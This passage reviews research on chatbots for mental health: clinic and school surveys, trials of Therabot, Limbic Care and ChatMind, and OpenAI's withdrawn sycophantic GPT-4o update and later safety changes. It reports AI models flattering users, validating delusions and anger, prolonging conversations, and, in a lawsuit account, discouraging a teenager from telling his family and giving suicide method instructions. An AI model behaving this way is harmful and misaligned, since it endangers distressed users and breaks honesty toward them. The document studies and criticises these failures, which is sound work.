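These limits were mostly about what people expected to do. The 62-year-old woman said she supposed she would phone her doctor if she were actively suicidal. In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) asked patients at a German psychotherapy clinic what they had actually done. Of the 197 chatbot users who answered the question, 61% had used a chatbot in a personal crisis, and 68% of those had found it unhelpful. Patients decided for themselves what counted as a crisis, so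 it could mean anything from a bad evening to suicidal thoughts. One patient wrote of talking to a chatbot while planning a suicide attempt, "to have someone to talk to".

That is a poor record for the moments when immediate help matters most. A chatbot can be unhelpful without being harmful, though, and nobody asked these patients how a helpline or a friend would have compared.

All 20 people in the UK interviews had had therapy before, and this shaped which uses of chatbots they considered acceptable. One said that nobody who hasn't had therapy should consult ChatGPT. The interviews included nobody who had never been able to get treatment, the group for whom the case for immediate access is strongest.

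### From ChatGPT to a psychiatrist

*Conversation-based AI for anxiety disorders might lower the threshold* (Grosshans, Paul and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman who had been socially anxious since adolescence. She had coped by avoiding people until she started a job with team meetings and presentations, where she blushed, trembled and felt her heart race. Her family doctor recommended psychotherapy, but she left three therapists after a few sessions each, partly because she was ashamed to describe her symptoms.

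She then used ChatGPT for several months. It explained how social anxiety works and suggested relaxation exercises and ways to face the situations she feared. She tried these suggestions. She found it a great relief to talk about her fears anonymously at any hour, and noticed that she was less anxious around people.

In time she began to doubt whether the advice was reliable, especially when ChatGPT recommended consulting a specialist. Her employer offered a text chat with a psychiatrist, with no camera. She used it and found she could talk more openly than before. The psychiatrist judged ChatGPT's explanations and exercises sound, and recommended group therapy and follow-up appointments. She agreed and also kept using ChatGPT.

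Unlike someone who asks a chatbot every night whether a symptom is dangerous, she used it for exercises in facing situations she had been avoiding, so instant access supported exposure rather than replacing it. Her employer's service also made the next step unusually easy. She said she would have found even that too hard without ChatGPT, but someone whose next step is a phone call and a four-month wait may not take it even with a chatbot's help.

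The report is one person's account, told after she had improved. Grosshans and colleagues didn't measure her anxiety before she started, and they were also treating her. A new job that forced her to meet coworkers every day may have helped too.

### The Therabot trial

Therabot is a therapy chatbot that uses generative AI to compose its replies. Researchers at Dartmouth have developed it since 2019. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports Therabot's first clinical trial, with 210 American adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Each had major depression, generalized anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 participants to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list.

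The first group had unlimited access to the app for four weeks, with daily prompts to use it. They could keep using it for another four weeks without prompts. Standard questionnaires measured their symptoms at the start, after four weeks and after eight.

Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with generalized anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among those at risk of an eating disorder. All three groups improved significantly more than people on the waiting list, at both four and eight weeks.

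Of the participants assigned to Therabot, 95% tried it, and they sent an average of 260 messages over about six hours in total. They often started conversations without a prompt, and use rose at difficult times such as the middle of the night. Almost three-quarters were receiving no other treatment. Participants rated their working relationship with Therabot about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a therapist.

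Staff also monitored Therabot, stepping in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and correcting it 13 times after inappropriate replies such as medical advice. Together, these come to about one intervention for every four people given the chatbot, although some people may have needed several. Michael Heinz, who led the trial, told Dartmouth that no generative AI is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

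### What a waiting list leaves open

A waiting list is a fair comparison for someone who would otherwise get no treatment, because that person is choosing between using the chatbot and going without. Because the team assigned people at random, natural recovery should have been about equally common in both groups and can't easily explain the difference between them.

The percentages, by contrast, compare users' scores before and after, so they can include improvement that would have happened without the chatbot. For example, if the average depression score fell from 16 to 8 with a chatbot and from 16 to 12 on a waiting list, users' scores would have halved, but only four of the eight points would be an effect of being given the chatbot.

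The comparison also doesn't show which part of the chatbot helped. Participants knew whether they had it, and people who expect to improve may rate themselves more generously. Writing about a problem every day might help no matter who replies. People on a waiting list may also put off other steps, such as joining a gym or seeing a doctor, because they know help is coming, which would make the chatbot look more effective than it is.

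The groups differed in more than immediate access. Therabot users could talk to the chatbot at any hour, but they also got daily reminders and a treatment designed by specialists, so a chatbot available for only half an hour each evening might have worked as well.

Jacobson said the results were comparable to those of gold-standard cognitive therapy. The trial had no group treated by a therapist, so that claim rests on comparing different studies with different patients. Heinz and colleagues call for trials with an active control, meaning a group that gets some other form of help, and for a comparison with a similar amount of in-person therapy.

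### Trials with an active control

In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 540 American adults to use either Limbic Care, a generative AI app, or a digital workbook for six weeks. The participants had symptoms of anxiety or depression and weren't in therapy. CBT teaches people to examine unhelpful thoughts and change the habits that keep a problem going. The app and the workbook offered the same lessons and exercises on worry, low mood or sleep.

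People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but the app did not improve anxiety or depression more than the workbook did. The researchers had predicted that it would, and had planned a trial large enough to detect a difference. Most or all of them worked for Limbic, the company that makes the app, so a disappointing result for its product is more credible.

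This comparison is especially relevant to immediate access because a workbook is also available at any hour. The app added conversation, which brought people back more often but did not make them measurably better than the workbook did. Anxiety fell further among people who chose the app's guided sessions, but they may have been more motivated to begin with. The trial had no untreated group, so both tools may have helped equally, or people may have improved anyway.

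Kuta and colleagues compared a therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT. They assigned 147 adults, none in psychiatric treatment, to one of three groups for three weeks. The first group used ChatMind, a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, which helps people find a small next step. The second talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and the third used neither chatbot.

| Change in symptoms, compared with no chatbot | ChatMind | ChatGPT |
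|---|---|---|
| Depression, main questionnaire (0 to 27) | 2.7 points lower (d = 0.47) | 2.5 points lower (d = 0.44) |
| Depression, second questionnaire | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Anxiety | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Well-being | No significant difference | No significant difference |

This is rare experimental evidence that a general-purpose chatbot can ease depression, but it is weak. The improvements were smaller than the roughly 3.3 points that researchers usually consider noticeable to a patient. At least a third of participants didn't complete the final survey. The comparison between ChatGPT and no chatbot wasn't part of the original plan, and the team didn't correct for the number of tests it ran.

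The two chatbots did about equally well, but the groups were so small that either could have had a moderate advantage (the 95% range runs from d = 0.46 in ChatMind's favour to 0.39 in ChatGPT's). The team told people to talk to ChatGPT three times a week for at least ten minutes. That schedule is closer to regular appointments than to asking whenever a worry appears, so the trial doesn't test the pattern of use that concerns clinicians in OCD.

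Immediate relief seems most attractive for anxiety, but the pooled evidence is most disappointing there. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combined ten randomized trials with 1,301 participants. Chatbots reduced depression (d = 0.40) but had almost no effect on anxiety (d = 0.03), and the range around the anxiety estimate excludes even a small benefit of d = 0.2. However, eight of the ten chatbots chose their replies from a prepared set, so generative ones could do better. Therabot's result for anxiety supports this possibility, although its trial compared it only with a waiting list.

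### What a therapy chatbot adds

The trials tested more than round-the-clock access to a language model. The next table compares two of the therapy chatbots with ChatGPT as participants used it in the study by Kuta and colleagues.

| Feature | Therabot | Limbic Care | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment content | Training material that researchers based on established therapies | Lessons and exercises from CBT | Whatever the model wrote |
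| Aim | Fewer symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating | A six-week course on worry, low mood or sleep | A talk about whatever was bothering the person |
| Supervision | Staff reviewed conversations and could step in | Software checked users' messages and the chatbot's replies | None from the researchers |
| Crisis procedure | A button to call emergency services or a crisis line | Directions to crisis services | ChatGPT's own safeguards |

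A defined aim gives people a stopping point, because someone who has finished the week's exercise on worry can close the app. Supervision let Therabot's staff correct a bad reply and contact the person who had received it. Without supervision, the 28 incidents would have gone unanswered.

Unlike ChatGPT, which anyone can open, the trials also restricted who could take part. Limbic's trial excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves, and Kuta's excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment.

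Therapy chatbots may have little effect on the population if few people use them. In the German clinic, 62% of chatbot users named ChatGPT, and almost nobody named a product built for mental health. Ash was one such product, a free app for everyday emotional difficulties. Its company withdrew it from the UK in January 2026 because it was unclear how regulators would classify it. For *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 393 former users over the next two months about where they had turned for support.

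General-purpose chatbots had become the main source of support for 27% of them, and another 26% had no support. Private therapists were the main source for 8% and the National Health Service (NHS) for 5%. Of the 157 people who now used general-purpose chatbots for support, 78% cited instant access as a reason and 74% cited cost. Only 18% said they found the chatbots more helpful than the alternatives.

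If Ash had been keeping people from professional care, one might expect more of them to seek it after losing access to Ash. But only 5% of those invited answered the survey, nearly all the researchers worked for Ash's developer, and nobody had recorded what support people used before. Two months is also shorter than many NHS waits, so the survey was too early to show how many people would eventually see a professional.

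### Whether chatbots replace other help

The largest survey on this question covers 24,132 students in England, mostly aged 11 to 18, who answered at school between February and May 2025. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) reports that 662 of them (2.7%) had used a general-purpose chatbot for mental health support in the previous year.

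That is far below the American figures for young people, probably in part because the question was different. Researchers often ask what people use AI for and list mental health among the answers. In this survey, they asked where students had sought mental health support and listed AI beside doctors, school staff, friends and websites. A girl who complains to ChatGPT about her friends might choose "mental health" in the first kind of survey but not choose "AI" in this one. The survey is also more than a year old, and its schools were mainly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool.

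Of the 662 users, 92% had also sought other support, and 46% had used health or social services. The 92% includes students whose only other source was online, but about 83% had turned to a person or service offline. Only 52 students had used AI and nothing else, or about one in 460 of everyone surveyed. These are the students teachers and doctors are least likely to know about.

Users were more likely than other students to be lonely, anxious or depressed, and to go without enough food. Of these users, 56% called the chatbot helpful, 31% neither helpful nor unhelpful, and 13% unhelpful. Nearly two-thirds wanted more support than they had. Okechukwu and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be meeting only part of users' need for support. The figures are consistent with that, but students with more severe problems may want more support whatever they have already tried.

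The results were similar among adults already seeking treatment. The German clinic study covered 812 patients on their first visit, between October 2025 and March 2026, and 30% had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. The share was 27% among patients who had never had psychotherapy, 29.5% among those who had it in the past and 32% among those currently in it. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. If people mainly used chatbots because they couldn't get therapy, those already in therapy should have used them less.

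In McBain and colleagues' survey, 28% of young Americans who had recently discussed their mental health with a doctor had also asked a chatbot for advice, compared with 19% of all respondents. But the two kinds of help don't necessarily work together. Bernaerts and colleagues surveyed Belgian students, including 42 chatbot users who were or had been in treatment. Of these, 35 hadn't told their therapist about the chatbot, so the therapist couldn't notice if they were getting a different answer from it every night.

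### Why these surveys can't show a delay

People answered each of these surveys only once, so the results can't show whether chatbots hastened or delayed other help. Suppose two English students both tick "AI" and "school counsellor" for the past year. One saw the counsellor in September and used ChatGPT over Christmas, when the school was closed. The other began to feel very low in September, talked to ChatGPT most nights because it made the evenings bearable, and saw the counsellor in April. Both are counted as having used a chatbot alongside other help, even though using ChatGPT may have delayed the second student's counselling by seven months.

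The clinic study is also limited because it surveyed only people who had reached a clinic. It could therefore miss the worst outcomes, among any people whom chatbots kept away altogether, and the best, among any who felt better after talking to a chatbot and no longer needed an appointment.

Asking for dates would help a little, although people often misremember when they first felt ill. A clinic could learn more by randomly offering a chatbot to half the people on its waiting list, then recording who still came to their first appointment and how ill they were by then.

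Even with dates, it can be hard to tell whether using a chatbot delayed someone's care or was a first step toward it. If someone had surveyed the woman with social anxiety in her second month with ChatGPT, she would have seemed to have given up on therapists and replaced them with a chatbot. A year later she would have counted as using both. Those early months with ChatGPT may have made it possible for her to contact a psychiatrist, or she might have found the employer's service sooner without them.

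## ChatGPT's withdrawn update and its later changes for distressed users

Most people who turn to a chatbot when distressed use ChatGPT, so a change to its default model reaches far more of them than any therapy chatbot does. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. It withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

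### What OpenAI changed in training

OpenAI adjusts new versions of ChatGPT partly through preference training, which scores each reply using several reward signals. Some signals reward accuracy or safety, and others reward replies that users like. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and recent data.

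Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A man writes that his boss has ignored him all week and that he is going to resign tonight. One reply agrees with him, and another suggests waiting until Monday. The cautious reply scores 7 on the main signal and 5 on user feedback, while the agreeing reply scores 5 on the main signal and 9 on user feedback. User feedback makes up 20% of the total score, and engineers are considering two changes that would each raise that share by ten percentage points.

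| Share of the score from user feedback | Cautious reply | Agreeing reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| 30% (either change alone) | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| 40% (both changes) | 6.2 | 6.6 |

Engineers who tested each change separately would see the cautious reply score higher both times, but with both changes in place, training would push the model towards the reply that agrees with the user.

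In its first statement, which a user reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of test prompts covering subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to decide whether to release the model tracked sycophancy. Users also liked the new version in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave it to a small number of them and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users.

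For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) of the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period. Four of them said that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the A/B test, like the new training signal, measured users' approval, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well.

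OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release. Some thought HH felt slightly off, but OpenAI wrote that none had explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's sources remember a clearer warning. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts come from people with reputations to protect, so it's hard to know how explicit the warning was. In both accounts, OpenAI released the model because users liked it, despite its testers' doubts. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

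The risk of sycophancy was already well known. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, and a 2023 Anthropic study cited in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* found that models trained to predict human preferences often favour a well-written sycophantic reply over a more accurate one.

### Withdrawal, and a replacement that also flattered

OpenAI finished releasing HH, an update to ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained about the flattery. One who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" got a reply saying the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

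OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was also sycophantic. They say OpenAI went back only as far as a late-March version because it wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. The reversal removed the most obvious flattery but probably left a good deal of subtler agreement with users in GPT-4o, which remained the default until August.

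OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give more weight to hands-on testers. It also said it would block a release over problems with a model's personality or honesty, even if users liked the model and the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It explained its earlier neglect by saying that people had come to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier. This only partly excuses the neglect, because OpenAI had been studying emotional use of ChatGPT since the previous autumn, in the work that led to Phang and colleagues' paper.

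### What the lawsuits brought out

Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. They also report that it eventually gave him instructions for a method. His parents sued in August. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

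OpenAI denied responsibility for his death and said ChatGPT had encouraged him to seek help, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. Both descriptions of the conversations can be accurate, because a chatbot could recommend a helpline a hundred times and still do serious harm with one later reply. That one reply would hardly change the chatbot's average score on a safety test.

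In another case, the estate of a woman killed by her son sued OpenAI. The son, who then killed himself, had held a series of delusional conversations with ChatGPT. The technology newsletter Platformer quotes the man's own son as blaming isolation and an AI that "affirmed every thought he had". This is a relative's explanation and doesn't establish the cause.

### The October 2025 changes

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in August 2025 and reported that it gave over 25% fewer inadequate replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. On 3 October it updated GPT-5 for conversations with people in distress. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors had helped by writing ideal answers, rating replies or advising on what a good reply should contain. OpenAI turned their input into detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour, which it used to train and grade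 the model. It also began moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks.

The table gives the results from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). "Undesired" replies are those that did not fully meet the company's guidelines.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
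| Users showing possible signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in undesired replies in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Acceptable replies in a difficult automated test, August's GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Acceptable replies in the same test, October's GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |

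The suicide figure counts users whose conversations contained explicit signs of planning or intent. Emotional reliance refers to signs of an attachment to ChatGPT that interferes with a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. It overlaps with emotional dependence, but OpenAI infers reliance from conversations, whereas researchers usually measure dependence with a questionnaire.

In an example OpenAI published of the new behaviour, a frightened user writes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The reply acknowledges the fear but tells them plainly that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts. It then offers a calming exercise and suggests talking to a doctor or a trusted friend. Much as a therapist would, it sympathises with the feeling without agreeing with the belief.

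The same reply ends by asking what frightens the user most. In another example, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. ChatGPT tells them they deserve connection with others too, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. A closing question can be sensible when someone is terrified, but it's a less obvious choice for someone who may already be talking to the chatbot too much. The October work dealt more with what ChatGPT says to such a person than with how long the conversation lasts.

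### How OpenAI counts rare conversations

OpenAI estimates the weekly shares with automated systems that search conversations for signs of distress. Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when the signs are rare.

Suppose 70 of 100,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A detector finds 90% of them, or 63 people, and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, or about 100 people. Most of the flags are then wrong, and counting all 163 would give a rate of 0.16% instead of 0.07%. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people who are ill. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and warns that its estimates may change materially. It gives no error rates for its detectors, so outsiders can't tell how far off the figures might be.

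False alarms can also affect users directly. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) describes a Reddit user who was arguing with ChatGPT about a factual error when it repeatedly sent links to a mental health crisis line.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people and 0.15% was 1.2 million. The groups overlap, so the three figures can't be added together. They describe a single week, and the number of people over a year would be larger unless the same people appeared every week.

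The numbers don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, which is common anyway. Platformer cites National Alliance on Mental Illness figures showing that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. But whatever caused the distress, a small change in the model matters at ChatGPT's scale. OpenAI published the 65% reduction in inadequate replies without the starting rate. Assuming a starting rate of 10% for illustration, and one reply to each of those 560,000 people, the update would cut the number of inadequate replies from 56,000 to 19,600.

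### How much the model improved

The automated scores probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI built the tests around conversations that its existing models had handled badly, which puts the older model at a disadvantage. For example, two equally good models might each fail in 10 of every 100 conversations, with no tendency to fail in the same ones. If a tester collects only the conversations in which the first model failed, that model will score 0% on them and the second about 90%.

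The tests also changed. The August model scored 51% on emotional reliance in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) and 69% in a report published two weeks later. Because the model was the same, the difference is a good reason not to compare scores from different reports.

The estimates from real use don't rely on hand-picked conversations, and the clinicians' ratings don't depend on an automated grader. The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies, but they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable. A score of 97% means that nearly all of the model's replies satisfied OpenAI's guides according to the automated grader, though clinicians would probably dispute some of them.

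Outside tests also found improvement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognizing mental health problems, though still poor at noticing harmful patterns across a long conversation. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on the four-week trial also found a significant improvement, except in replies to people who felt addicted to chatbots. The improvement is very likely real, though probably smaller than the jump from 27% to 92% suggests.

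### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Some users had found GPT-5 colder from the start. OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then reversed the decision within 24 hours after paying customers complained, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to other models and some preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

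In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which it described as more conversational. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the model did slightly worse than the October model on mental health and emotional reliance. The next table gives the published scores as failure rates. The 2026 figures come from a later test, described below, so they can't be compared with those from 2025.

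| Test | Model | Failures on mental health | Failures on emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed conversations, 2025 | GPT-5, August | 74.9% | 31.2% |
| | GPT-5, October | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| | GPT-5.1 Instant, November | 11.7% | 5.5% |
| Simulated users, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 1.9% | 3.9% |

Acceptable replies on mental health fell from 94% to 88%, so failures doubled. Failures on emotional reliance nearly quadrupled. Most of the 2025 test conversations were very long and already contained bad replies from older models, much like the tests Mehta and colleagues suggest.

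OpenAI released GPT-5.1 anyway, six months after promising to block releases over bad behaviour. It had some grounds for doing so, since the new model was still much better than August's. Early measurements from real use also showed it doing slightly better on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance, though both changes were too uncertain to rely on. OpenAI reported that the next version, GPT-5.2, improved on both measures. The episode doesn't show that warmth causes worse replies, because OpenAI also changed other things.

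OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, so that was still at least a couple of hundred thousand people. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes some who tried to recreate it. They could do so because OpenAI kept the model available to software developers (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

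Changes meant to protect users can also hurt those who are already attached to a chatbot. One man had spent months building a romantic companion in ChatGPT, and told researchers that OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o had "lobotomized" her. He tried to move her to another product and got what he called "a xerox of a Xerox". A sudden change can take away support that someone relies on without giving them a say, though his distress doesn't show that OpenAI should have kept the model.

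### What developers measured in 2026

By August 2026, OpenAI was testing its models with simulated users who respond to what the model writes, so a conversation can go wrong in different ways. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports no significant change from the previous default model in results for mental health or emotional reliance. The failure rate for self-harm rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, a statistically significant increase.

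OpenAI released the model because live tests had shown no increase in undesired replies. This reasoning was sounder than in April 2025, because OpenAI now used live tests to check for bad replies and not just users' approval. But the tests may still have been too small to detect an increase. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 50 of every 100,000 messages contain signs of suicidal thinking. If the share of bad replies to those messages rose from 1% to 3%, a test of 100,000 messages would contain one extra bad reply, too few to distinguish from chance. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring the model and investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed.

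OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports better results than GPT-5.6 Sol for users under 18, including on emotional reliance. It also says that models should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age.

The safety reports for GPT-5.1 and the August 2026 models have no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may test for it without publishing the results. Its mental health test covers the most dangerous form, agreement with delusions, but would not detect a chatbot that always takes the user's side in, say, a quarrel with a sister. That kind of agreement is much more common, and Cheng and colleagues found that it made people less willing to apologize.

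Users kept complaining about ChatGPT's sycophancy after the April withdrawal. Noshin and Sultana collected 3,600 Reddit posts from the second half of 2025, along with their comments. One user had asked ChatGPT about a conflict with a colleague, and it replied that the colleague had been disrespectful and praised the user's bravery. The user later decided that they had read too much into the situation. Because the researchers searched for words associated with sycophancy, the posts can't show how common such replies were. Some posts may also describe experiences with older models.

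Anthropic reported sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. This rate can't be compared with OpenAI's scores, because Anthropic sampled ordinary requests while OpenAI chose difficult ones, and each company graded its own product by its own rules. Outside researchers have compared Google's Gemini with other models. For example, an older version of Gemini came last in Au Yeung and colleagues' test with simulated delusional users. Independent tests of every company's current models on the same conversations would be more useful than three sets of in-house scores.

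### Do commercial incentives favour agreement?

Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, argue that sycophancy and heavy use result from how companies make money. Users come to a chatbot because other help is too expensive or unavailable. They feel better when it validates them, so they come back, and the company benefits. This can happen without anyone intending harm. If validation brings people back, a company that keeps choosing the version with the most returning users will tend to end up with a validating chatbot.

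The team first interviewed 18 adults in the United States who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, and eight of them kept a diary for four weeks. Most of the 18 had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal ones. The diaries describe sessions of fifteen minutes to four hours.

Several participants had trouble ending conversations. One noticed that every chat ended with more questions, and another told the chatbot to stop, but it replied that it wouldn't bother them. Some wrote instructions telling the chatbot to avoid "glazing", slang for flattery. Participants generally knew about the risks but kept using the chatbot because they had no better option. One had stopped therapy because of the cost and used the chatbot to "pick my own brain".

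These interviews are good evidence of how the products feel to use, but they can't show why companies built them that way, because the participants had no inside knowledge. A chatbot may end a reply with a question simply because raters found that helpful. Vecchione and colleagues accept that sycophancy may be an unintended result of training. They disclose that they began by believing existing rules for AI were inadequate, and note that their small, self-selected sample may include unusually reflective users.

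The better evidence on motives comes from inside OpenAI. By April 2025, OpenAI had made the rate at which people returned daily or weekly an important measure of success, and HH did well on it. In October, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A memo sent with the declaration set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. GPT-5.1, the more conversational model, came out the following month.

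OpenAI replies that it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said that the company looks at whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". People do return to useful tools, but a return rate doesn't show whether someone came back because last night's advice worked or because the worry returned, so a woman who asks every evening whether her heartbeat is normal would count as a success.

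OpenAI also made decisions that are hard to explain as attempts to increase use. It withdrew HH within days, although the users in its A/B test had liked it. It made GPT-5 less validating and eventually removed GPT-4o, knowing that some paying customers would be upset. A flat monthly subscription brings in the same revenue however many messages a subscriber sends, so it gives a company more reason to keep subscribers than to prolong their conversations. Advertising would give a company more reason to prolong them.

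On balance, the evidence supports a moderate version of the incentive argument. OpenAI has acknowledged that it released a sycophantic model because users responded well to it, and the pressure to increase use continued afterwards. This doesn't show that OpenAI intended ChatGPT to flatter people. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reported that experts see no easy fix for the problem, which would be true even for a company that didn't care about growth.

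Public criticism also seems to correct obvious sycophancy better than subtle sycophancy. Users laughed when the update HH praised a cereal café, and it was withdrawn by Tuesday. OpenAI went back to the March version, which agreed with users less conspicuously. When a chatbot agrees that a user's colleague was disrespectful, the user has little reason to complain, so a company that relies on complaints and return rates will rarely learn that the reply was wrong.

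## Design changes that add questions, pauses and routes to other people

OpenAI judged its October 2025 changes mainly by what ChatGPT wrote to people in distress. But a better reply may not help the user, and it can take weeks to find out whether it did. Most tests of design changes measure only the replies. Researchers sometimes ask people how they feel or what they intend to do, but very rarely check on them later.

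### Turning claims into questions

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask Don't Tell* that chatbots are less sycophantic when users ask a question than when they state an opinion. They wrote 40 yes/no questions with no clear answer, ten each on hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. A language model turned each question into ten matching claims. For example, "Is it better to stay friends with an ex?" might become "I am convinced that it's better to stay friends with an ex." GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all the questions and claims, and two of those models graded each reply for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

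Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while replies to claims scored about three and a half points higher, and the score rose as the user sounded more certain. The team then tried three ways to lower the score. The table, calculated from the published estimates, shows how much each one reduced the odds of a more sycophantic score.

| Change | Fall in the odds |
|---|---|
| Telling the model not to be sycophantic | 46% |
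| Having the model rephrase the claim as a question before answering | 62% |
| Having a second model rephrase it, so that the answering model gets only the question | 81% |

The last method may work best because the answering model gets no information about how sure the user was. But no person read these replies. Since the questions had no clear answers, a low score means that a reply was balanced, not that it was correct.

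Rephrasing statements as questions also doesn't solve two of the harder problems. "How do I find closure now that my sister has abandoned me?" is already a question, so rephrasing doesn't remove its assumption about the sister. People with OCD usually ask questions too, such as whether they could have hit someone with the car.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, had six models consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This cut sycophancy to near zero, and the models still responded to real evidence. Telling a model outright not to be sycophantic helped less and sometimes backfired. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 tended to favour the user when the user was one of the parties it was judging, and that the same kind of instruction made it significantly biased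 against the user. The instruction had almost no effect on a small Qwen model.

Plain instructions sometimes work. Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* that telling models not simply to agree cut the number of replies that went along with delusions by 73.8% in a Georgia Tech simulation. An instruction that works for one model and subject may not work for another, and developers should check that it hasn't made replies antagonistic toward users.

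### Asking the user to think

A chatbot can also leave some of the thinking to the user. It might ask someone who is angry with their sister how she would tell the story. The agreeing model in Cheng and colleagues' live chats seldom considered the other person's point of view, though a reply that does can still excuse the user.

Lee describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem of their own with one of three chatbots. The chatbot that validated people's views was the best liked and the one they were keenest to use again. Those whose chatbot challenged their views felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking more fully. The third chatbot, which had no special instructions, had much the same effects as the validating one.

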